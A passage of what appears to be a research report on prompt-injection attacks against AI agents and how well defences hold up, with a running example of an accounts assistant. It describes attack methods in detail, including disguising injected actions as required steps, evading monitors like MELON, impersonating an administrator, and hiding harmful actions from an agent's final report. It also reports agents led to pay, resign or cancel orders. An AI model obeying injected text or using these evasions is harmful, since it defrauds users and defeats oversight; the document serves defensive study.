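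Zverev and colleagues trained several models with this change on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no attacks. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of models that had the same training but only special markers around the data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the team gave injected instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the model carried them out almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself helped.

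An earlier method added a learned offset to the embeddings of data but made almost no difference on average. A probe could tell instructions from data perfectly in the first layer, but in later layers the distinction faded until it was roughly as weak as in an ordinary model. Labelling text as it enters the model is therefore not enough, because the model also has to keep using the label.

ASIDE did poorly in a later test on agents. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, adapted it to gpt-oss-20b and tried it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that require tool calls. Three of the researchers who developed ASIDE took part, so an unfair implementation is unlikely to explain the result. With no attack, the unmodified model completed 63% of the tasks, while the ASIDE version completed 9 out of 95. In one task, the user asked it to pay a bill. It read the file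 containing the bill and wrote text that resembled a tool call, but never made the payment. No injection attack on the ASIDE version succeeded in AgentDojo, but this is weak evidence of security because the model could hardly act at all. ASIDE was designed for single exchanges and the adapted version was also trained on them, so better training data might help.

*Heads of Security* proposes changing attention instead. Each attention head has a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The weight the head gives to a token is multiplied by a gate that depends on whether the application has marked that token as trusted. Training sets the gates separately for each head, so some heads can give an email little weight while others still use it.

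Shilov and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs and refines against a particular defence. Another model learned to write the injections by trial and error. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time on the unmodified gpt-oss-20b and 10% on the gated version. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99% and 1%.

The gates gave less protection against an attacker who knew the model's weights. Such an attacker could still reach a 50% success rate on gpt-oss-20b with roughly three times as much computation. The gates also made the assistant less useful. Llama completed 18.3% of one set of agent tasks with them, down from 33.7% without them. Closing every gate completely would certainly block injected instructions, but it would also stop the assistant from reading documents such as invoices. Some gates therefore have to stay open, and training determines what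 the model does with the text that gets through.

Penman's method adds a mark at nearly every layer of the model. When the application marks a passage as untrusted, small trained components adjust the model's internal numbers at that passage only, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised separation from 24.3% to 98.8%, and the model still carried out genuine instructions as often as before. The success rate of a fixed list of known attacks fell from 99.0% to 0.5%. But an attacker who could use the model's internal numbers to search for an effective text succeeded on 72% of 50 items. Further training against such attacks reduced this to 14%.

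Penman likens the mark to the setting that stops a processor from running data as a program, but notes a difference. A processor does not run data marked as non-executable, whatever the data contains. A language model's response to the mark is learned and depends partly on the text itself. Although no text can create or remove the mark, an attacker can therefore search for wording that produces the wrong response.

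It is still uncertain whether anyone can build a language model with that kind of enforcement. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that models without it cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection, but the proof does not rule out a different design that has it.

### When the assistant should act on what it reads

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not suit every application. Schneier on Security predicts that a researcher will someday achieve it, but also argues that the influence of data on a model's behaviour is "a feature, not a bug". People use agents partly because an agent can work out how to reach a loosely defined goal. It may have to learn an unfamiliar program from a manual, or follow the installation steps on a web page. In both cases the user wants the agent to act on instructions that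 somebody else wrote.

AgentDojo's ordinary tasks include examples of this. In one, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a website. In the bill-payment task, the file contains a request to transfer the money to a specified account, and the agent should do so. An invoice is also a request for payment, and the clerk has asked the accounts assistant to deal with such requests, so the emails are supposed to influence whom the assistant pays, how much and when.

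The web page with the parameterised query avoids this difficulty because its programmer decided in advance what the command would do and left a slot only for the invoice number. The clerk's request leaves much more undecided, and the assistant has to read the emails to find out which actions the request calls for. The model can't do this job unless emails can affect its actions, so it has to distinguish a supplier's legitimate request from a stranger's fraudulent one.

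Whether a model should follow an instruction can depend entirely on what the user has authorised. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a model running an email program has to summarise some messages. In one of them, a colleague planning a team event asks for a confirmation email, and the model sends it. This is a mistake, because the developer had told the model not to act on requests in emails. Another employee might want an assistant to answer such messages, in which case sending the confirmation would be correct.

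A more useful rule would let an agent follow some of the instructions it finds in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the software would have to identify those instructions and decide which were acceptable. Web browsers do something similar with programs that a page loads from elsewhere. The site's owner can specify which sources to allow, and the browser can restrict what embedded content may do. Agents have no dependable equivalent of either measure, because it is hard to establish where an instruction in a prompt came from, and any restriction inside the model works only with some probability. The site's owner also knows what the page is for, whereas an agent's user may decide the details of a task only as the work proceeds.

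Even if a model could keep instructions apart from data, an attacker could still redirect a payment by supplying false data. An email that gives a new account number for a supplier need not contain any instruction for the model to ignore. Parameterised queries have the same limit, because a database will store a fraudster's account number like any other value.

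## Do defences that train the model or filter its input survive an attacker who adapts?

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so developers have tried to make them less likely to follow instructions in untrusted content. Some change how the prompt presents an email or web page, while others screen the text with a second model or train the main model on examples of attacks. These defences often did well against lists of known attacks, but most failed once an attacker could study the defence and keep revising the attack.

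### Marking and repeating text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described an early approach that worked entirely through the prompt, with three ways to show a model which words come from outside. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the accounts assistant might receive "please^pay^this^invoice". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a notation such as base64, which a capable model can still read. The prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

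Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents that each told the model to forget its task and answer with a single keyword. Without spotlighting, around 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarization, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread the encoded text, which made it worse at its ordinary work, while GPT-4 handled encoding well.

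Hines and colleagues also considered an attacker who has seen the prompt. Such an attacker can type the closing delimiter to end the marked passage early, much as a stray quotation mark ends a value in an SQL command. They therefore advised against delimiting and suggested using a new random mark for every request. If the mark has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*ᵏ. The mark is then very hard to forge, but the right wording may still get the model to obey a command, as it may with Penman's mark inside the model.

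Sandwiching, another method from this period, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last. The position of a defensive prompt does make a difference. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a warning placed after the retrieved text protected Gemini 2.0 much better than a description of injection attacks placed before it.

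### Classifiers that look for injections

A separate classifier can check each email before the main model reads it. Developers usually train a small language model on harmless text and known injections until it gives high scores to text that resembles an injection. The application then blocks any email that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail, since even an ordinary invoice asks its reader to do something. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) note in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that the developers of one classifier, PIGuard, also released a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, to measure how often detectors raise false alarms.

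Two newer detectors test how a text affects a model's behaviour. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them secret-knowledge defences, because they use a test that is hidden from the attacker. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model does not repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same retrieved text, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the accounts assistant tries to make the same payment in both runs, the instruction to pay probably came from an email, since the request in the second run did not mention a payment.

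### Training the model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, a method of training a model to follow a ranking like the chain of command described earlier. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training exercises of this kind. In one, the developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and a user tries to extract it. A program checks whether the model revealed the PIN, and the model earns a reward if it did not.

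Two other methods from that time, StruQ and SecAlign, focus on the boundary between instructions and data. Copty and colleagues explain that StruQ uses a front end to put instructions and data into separate parts of a fixed format, and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign trains on preferences between answers. For the accounts assistant, one training item would contain the clerk's request, an email with an injected order, and two possible answers, one that handles the request and ignores the order and one that carries out the order. Training makes the second answer less probable relative to the first. SecAlign's successor, Meta SecAlign, appeared in 2025.

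These methods drew their training attacks from a small number of templates. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated attacks automatically instead. They wrote a wide variety of conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to private information, then ran attack programs to find injections that worked on the model. To get a safe answer for each attack, they ran the model again with a warning in the prompt and kept the answers that did what the user asked and ignored the injection. Each training pair combined a conversation containing a successful attack with one of these answers.

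On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the new model. The most effective, TAP, uses a language model to propose many rewordings and develops the most promising. It stole a passport number through an email tool in 53.6% of cases and through a calendar tool in 94.6%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar, so the training may have generalised less well than the first result suggested. Training worked far better against an attack that builds strings of random-looking tokens, whose success rate on the calendar task fell from 98.6% to zero.

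### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaking. All the attacks followed the same loop, which proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the promising ones, and uses them to write new candidates. They ran this loop in four ways:

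- **Gradients.** With access to the model's weights, a program can calculate which changes of token would make the desired output more probable. This is unreliable for text, and they used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries per session and sees the defended system's response and a score each time. After many sessions, training adjusts the attacker's weights to favour whatever scored well.
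- **Search.** A language model rewrites candidates from a large pool, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 tries.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defence they faced, if any.

The automated attacks did as follows:

| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success rate |
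|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt, against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model, against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
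| Protect AI | Classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Search | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | Search | 95% |

The contestants as a group beat every challenge they were set. Of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked, the contestants broke all 29 and the program broke 69%.

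Many of the successful texts disguised the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, such as logging a request or validating an account. Sandwiching does not help against this, because a model that has just reread the clerk's request may conclude that the extra step is needed to fulfil it. Against MELON, the search found injections that told the model to behave differently if it was only writing a summary, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing how it worked raised that to 95%.

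Against spotlighting and sandwiching, static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with over 95% for the search. The 1% comes from spotlighting on Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% without, so spotlighting barely helped even against a static attack. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, although a 47% success rate is still far too high for an accounts department to accept.

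### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A static test uses attacks written by people who had not seen the defence. The defence's developers may have trained it on the same attacks or similar ones, so a good score may only show that it recognises those attacks. He et al. consider a detector that decides whether to block a text based on certain features, such as its vocabulary or format. The attacker has to find another text that leads the agent to the same action but that the detector lets through. A request for a payment, for example, can be worded in many ways, so the attacker can keep the request and change whatever features the detector measures. In one of their examples, a command rewritten as a note about what a meeting had agreed got past a classifier that had learned to detect commands.

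Researchers on image recognition had already faced this problem. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and that a simple program could compute those changes from the classifier's gradients. Researchers published many defences, some at leading conferences, but variants of known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. Nasr and colleagues say that computing fresh attacks against the current model throughout training was the only approach that gave meaningful robustness. Even this protected only against the kinds of change used in training.

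Researchers testing image classifiers had programs that reliably exposed a weak defence with little computation. No program does this as well for text, so language models are harder to test in this respect, and people still outperformed automated search. Testing has also lagged behind the attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025 and found that 14 used automated optimisation, while researchers still tested defences mainly on handwritten templates.

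A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure. Shi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations the attack optimised against the defence did worse than one developed on an undefended model. They suspect that the defences gave the optimiser poor feedback without making the model safe. Tests of *RAISED* (October 2026), a training defence, ran into a similar problem. In most set-ups, an adaptive attack program scored zero on every attempt, so it had no signal to improve on. The researchers did not count these failures in the defence's favour, and claim robustness only against static attacks.

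### Budgets and layers

One objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that its attackers had unusual advantages. They could make hundreds of attempts and, when attacking a classifier, could see its confidence score. A stranger who emails the accounts department can do neither. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers these advantages deliberately, to learn whether each defence works rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Encryption can still be secure under that assumption, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer that protection.

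Most successful searches used only a small share of the attempts allowed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. These medians understate the difficulty because they leave out the searches that never succeeded. Even so, a criminal could probably afford many of these attacks. Shi and colleagues found that an effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash could cost less than $10. For an outsider, the lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle than cost, because they would have to practise on a copy of the assistant and hope that the attack also works on the real one.

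Another objection is that Nasr and colleagues set out to test each defence separately, whereas a company can combine several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors with different mechanisms force an attacker to evade all of them at once. A second filter never makes the attacker's job easier, because the text must still pass the first. How much harder it makes the job depends on whether the filters fail on different texts. If both were trained on the same collection of injections, they will tend to fail on the same texts, and the second will add little.

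Nasr and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign in combination with the other defences. Against the trained model alone, the search succeeded 96% of the time, in a median of 37 attempts. Adding PIGuard hindered the search most, reducing its success rate to 64% and raising the median to 93 attempts, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%. Adding PromptGuard reduced task completion much less, but left the attack's success rate at 95%.

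### Training against an automated attacker

Since no fixed collection of attacks is enough, some developers now generate new ones continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The model uses this output to revise the injection, repeating the process several times before submitting a final version.

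OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. In one attack the system found, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. An update in December 2025 gave Atlas users a model trained against a new class of such attacks. OpenAI published no success rates with the update and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has an advantage in finding attacks because outside attackers can't see the agent's private reasoning, but it still has to find them before attackers do.

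By July 2026, OpenAI was training an attacker model, GPT-Red, together with the models defending against it. In the method Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the attack, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task. GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when it faced a single defender, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

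Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One common attack imitates the model's own reasoning, as in the role confusion experiments described earlier. In tests where such text came through a chat message, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and all coding tasks, and it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it could try new attacks on GPT-5.6 in a set of office-style scenarios.

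This is a large improvement under adaptive attack, which the defences of 2024 did not achieve. But the company that ran the test built both the defence and the attacker, and the attacker also supplied the training data, so an attacker using different methods might do better.

GPT-Red also showed that an attack practised on a copy can work on the real system. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, which customers could message. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then sent the real machine a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

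### Stronger attackers and newer defences

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested seven recent models against an attacker that improves. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that worked in pairs, shared notes, and could see which injections had come closest to working. The group had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and in each one it tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

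Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven, resisted every attack within the first 150 attempts when the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after 320. A perfect result against one attacker was therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do against a better one. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight Chinese models each did so in 1%.

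These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around its models. They also targeted mostly harmless actions, to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to send money. In a smaller test with the protections on and AgentDojo's malicious goals, a version of their attack using a different model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. An older public attack program succeeded in 2.

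RETA, a June 2026 defence by He and colleagues, makes the model reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's task, instead of judging whether a text looks like an injection. To produce the training attacks, they rewarded an attacking model for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. In tests of six adaptive attacks on two small open models, every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%. Attack success rates had reached 50% against several older defences in their adaptive tests.

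This is encouraging, but He and colleagues used only 40 cases per model in their adaptive tests of the older defences, and RETA's own developers carried out the evaluation. RETA's rule also suits some tasks better than others. If a user asks for a summary, a payment clearly doesn't follow from the request. But the clerk asked the accounts assistant to schedule whatever is due, so a payment to the stranger could look like part of the job.

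*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an automated attacker that refined its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can look for a secret because the developer knows what it is. To stop a fraudulent payment, the accounts department's software would need something equally definite to check.

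## What is a low failure rate worth against someone who keeps trying?

By September 2026, the most robust models followed injected instructions in well under 1% of attempts on some tests. An accounts department might accept that error rate from a clerk who mistypes invoices, because the mistakes are random, mostly involve honest suppliers, and are noticed when somebody complains. The same rate offers much less protection when an attacker chooses the emails a model reads.

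### Reliability and security

Let *F* be the set of emails that make the assistant do something wrong, and *D* the mix of emails that suppliers normally send. The assistant's reliability depends on how often an email drawn from *D* is in *F*, while its security depends on whether *F* contains anything an attacker can use and how much work it takes to find it. The assistant can be very reliable even if *F* is huge, because the kind of email an attacker would write hardly ever occurs in *D*.

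"In application security, 99% is a failing grade," Willison says. He argues that if 1% of attacks can get through, an attacker will find one that does. He mostly agreed when The Economist suggested in 2025 that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge-builders, who built in redundancy because they could not be sure of the quality of their iron, but he made an exception for security.

Redundancy works for bridges because weak iron turns up by chance, and nobody deliberately moves the traffic onto the weakest girder. The assistant's ordinary payment errors are also scattered by chance, across many suppliers, most of whom will return the money. But an attacker makes every error they cause pay into their own account, then withdraws the money.

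### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts, 50% after 139 and 99% after 1,000. Making the model ten times as robust only makes the attacker need about ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if each attempt is an email.

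To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, *p* would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is that good would take roughly 300,000 attempts without a successful attack, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests models by attacking them, has run public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a forbidden outcome, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Contestants did not know which model they faced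 but saw its responses immediately. The agents' defences were the models' training and the rules in their prompts.

Contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to produce every kind of forbidden outcome. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a fraudulent payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The comparison was not controlled, because contestants chose their own methods. Of all individual attempts, 3.4% succeeded. The session rates are probably so much higher because a session could contain several attempts.

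The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack was enough in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. These figures describe an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that worked, so they don't show how many attempts a beginner would need.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only indirect injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The competition used 41 scenarios, four of them only in a trial round. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of a single email, file or web page and could see the conversation so far. The attacker also knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real outsider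 usually would not. One of the models, Meta SecAlign, had been trained specifically to resist injection, and most of the 13 ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. In one scenario, a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

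The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, over about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, over about 19,600. These rates are lower because an attack counted as a success only if it was also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those were concealed. The most robust models took it in 1% to 3%. If the accounts assistant's payments go out before anyone reads its report, the rates of harmful action are the relevant ones, because even an honest report would arrive too late to stop the payments.

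Contestants succeeded at a fairly steady rate against every model. If they had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the rate should have fallen.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula often overestimates how many scenarios an attacker can break. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts in each of the 37 main scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13.

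VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

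This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 1% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts per scenario the attacker will have broken about half of them, not 99%. Willison's maxim is therefore too strong as a prediction, since some attackers will keep trying and never succeed. It is still sound advice for designers, who rarely know in advance which scenarios are hard. An attacker who finds an easy one can concentrate on it, and the average rate then understates the danger.

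The formula also understates the risk because attackers can reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that has worked once is therefore far more likely to succeed than a new attempt with a 0.5% chance.

Suppose a thousand companies use the same assistant. An attacker who sends each of them a new, untested injection with a 0.5% chance of working can expect five successes. If the attacker instead practises on a private copy of the assistant, finding one text that works would take about 200 attempts on average. If that text then works half the time, sending it to all thousand companies would produce about 500 successes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, makes the same point about a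 single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes.

The figure of 500 is probably too high for real companies. Dziemian and colleagues reran each attack in the scenario it was written for, whereas companies give their assistants different instructions and tools. But some attacks need little adaptation. One contestant used 63 nearly identical texts to tell models they were inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

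Attacks also carry over between models, mainly from stronger to weaker ones. The researchers took 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a downloadable model, worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker gains little by practising on a free, weak model if the target is a robust one. But anyone can buy access to the robust model and practise on it directly.

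### How robust current models are

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a downloadable model from the American company Reflection, lists a first round in the last quarter of 2025 and later ones in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers use attacks from these rounds to test new models. Anthropic reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does so for a nearly identical set of 1,810.

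Anthropic also hired Gray Swan to attack its models with Shade, an automated attacker that revises its injections as it goes. The table combines these results with the Gemini 4 Argon results from the Google DeepMind study described earlier, in which a group of agents shared notes on their attacks.

| Model | Attack | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards around the model | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
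| Claude Fable 5.1 | Replayed from competitions | 1 | General misuse filters | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Replayed from competitions | 15 | General misuse filters | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed from competitions | 15 | OpenAI's safeguards | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Replayed from competitions | 15 | Any that Google's public service applies | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive, coding | 200 | General misuse filters | 38 of 40 scenarios |
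| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive, coding | 200 | The same, plus injection detectors | 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive, graphical interface | 200 | General misuse filters, with or without injection detectors | 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive, group of agents | 320 | None | 34 of 100 scenarios |

In the rows for replayed attacks, the percentage is the estimated chance of at least one success within the given number of attempts, averaged over scenarios. These rows favour the model because the attacks are fixed. Anthropic also publishes scores only for models that contestants had not attacked, since contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target. Fable 5.1's 1.0% therefore measures how well attacks developed against other models work on it.

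The adaptive coding test is probably harsher than real life, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. A stranger writing to the accounts department would not have that advantage. But the test also shows how much a result depends on the attacker. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and no injection detectors. A version trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

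All of Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 in that test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests is triggered. About 64% of requests triggered the filter. Shade never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those requests hadn't triggered the filter and may have contained weaker attacks. The filter was meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse, but it made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic's customers still have to judge the product as a whole, because an attacker can exploit whichever model answers.

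Anthropic's strongest protections did better on web browsing. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 test environments, using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 failed in ten environments without injection safeguards, and in none when a detector checked incoming text and a second classifier checked the agent's actions. This is good evidence that the extra layers help, but the attackers had not adapted to them.

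A measured failure rate of zero can mean very little. Reflection tested 11 downloadable models against one fixed injection, with no added warning about injections in the prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both had failure rates of 0.0% on a set of 949 attacked tasks. The report on Beam notes that such a result does not establish a zero failure rate against other attacks. Even for this one injection, no failures in 949 independent attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%. Beam's failure rate was 3.1%, and 0.3% when its prompt included an instruction to ignore instructions in tool results. When Shade had up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios.

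### What the trend shows

Models have become much harder to inject on any fixed set of attacks. On the Gray Swan set, the attacker's success rate with 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 6.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, the failure rate per attempt on indirect injections fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. These are rates in test environments, not probabilities of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the 3.77% figure. The card does not specify which safeguards were on in these internal tests.

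All these figures date from September 2026 or earlier. Anthropic upgraded Fable on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. One score changed more than sixfold between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so these figures may not hold for the November models.

More capable models are not reliably more robust. Across the 13 models in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods appear to matter more than general ability.

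Attackers improve too, and can use the same models. The newer Shade and the group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon both broke models that had resisted weaker attackers. So far, better training has made successful attacks harder, and on some tasks much harder, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every adaptive test in the table. The added difficulty matters most against criminals with small budgets, who may look for an easier victim. It gives less protection to a company valuable enough to justify a long search for a working attack, or to a product so widely used that one such attack would reach many victims.

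### When a residual rate is acceptable

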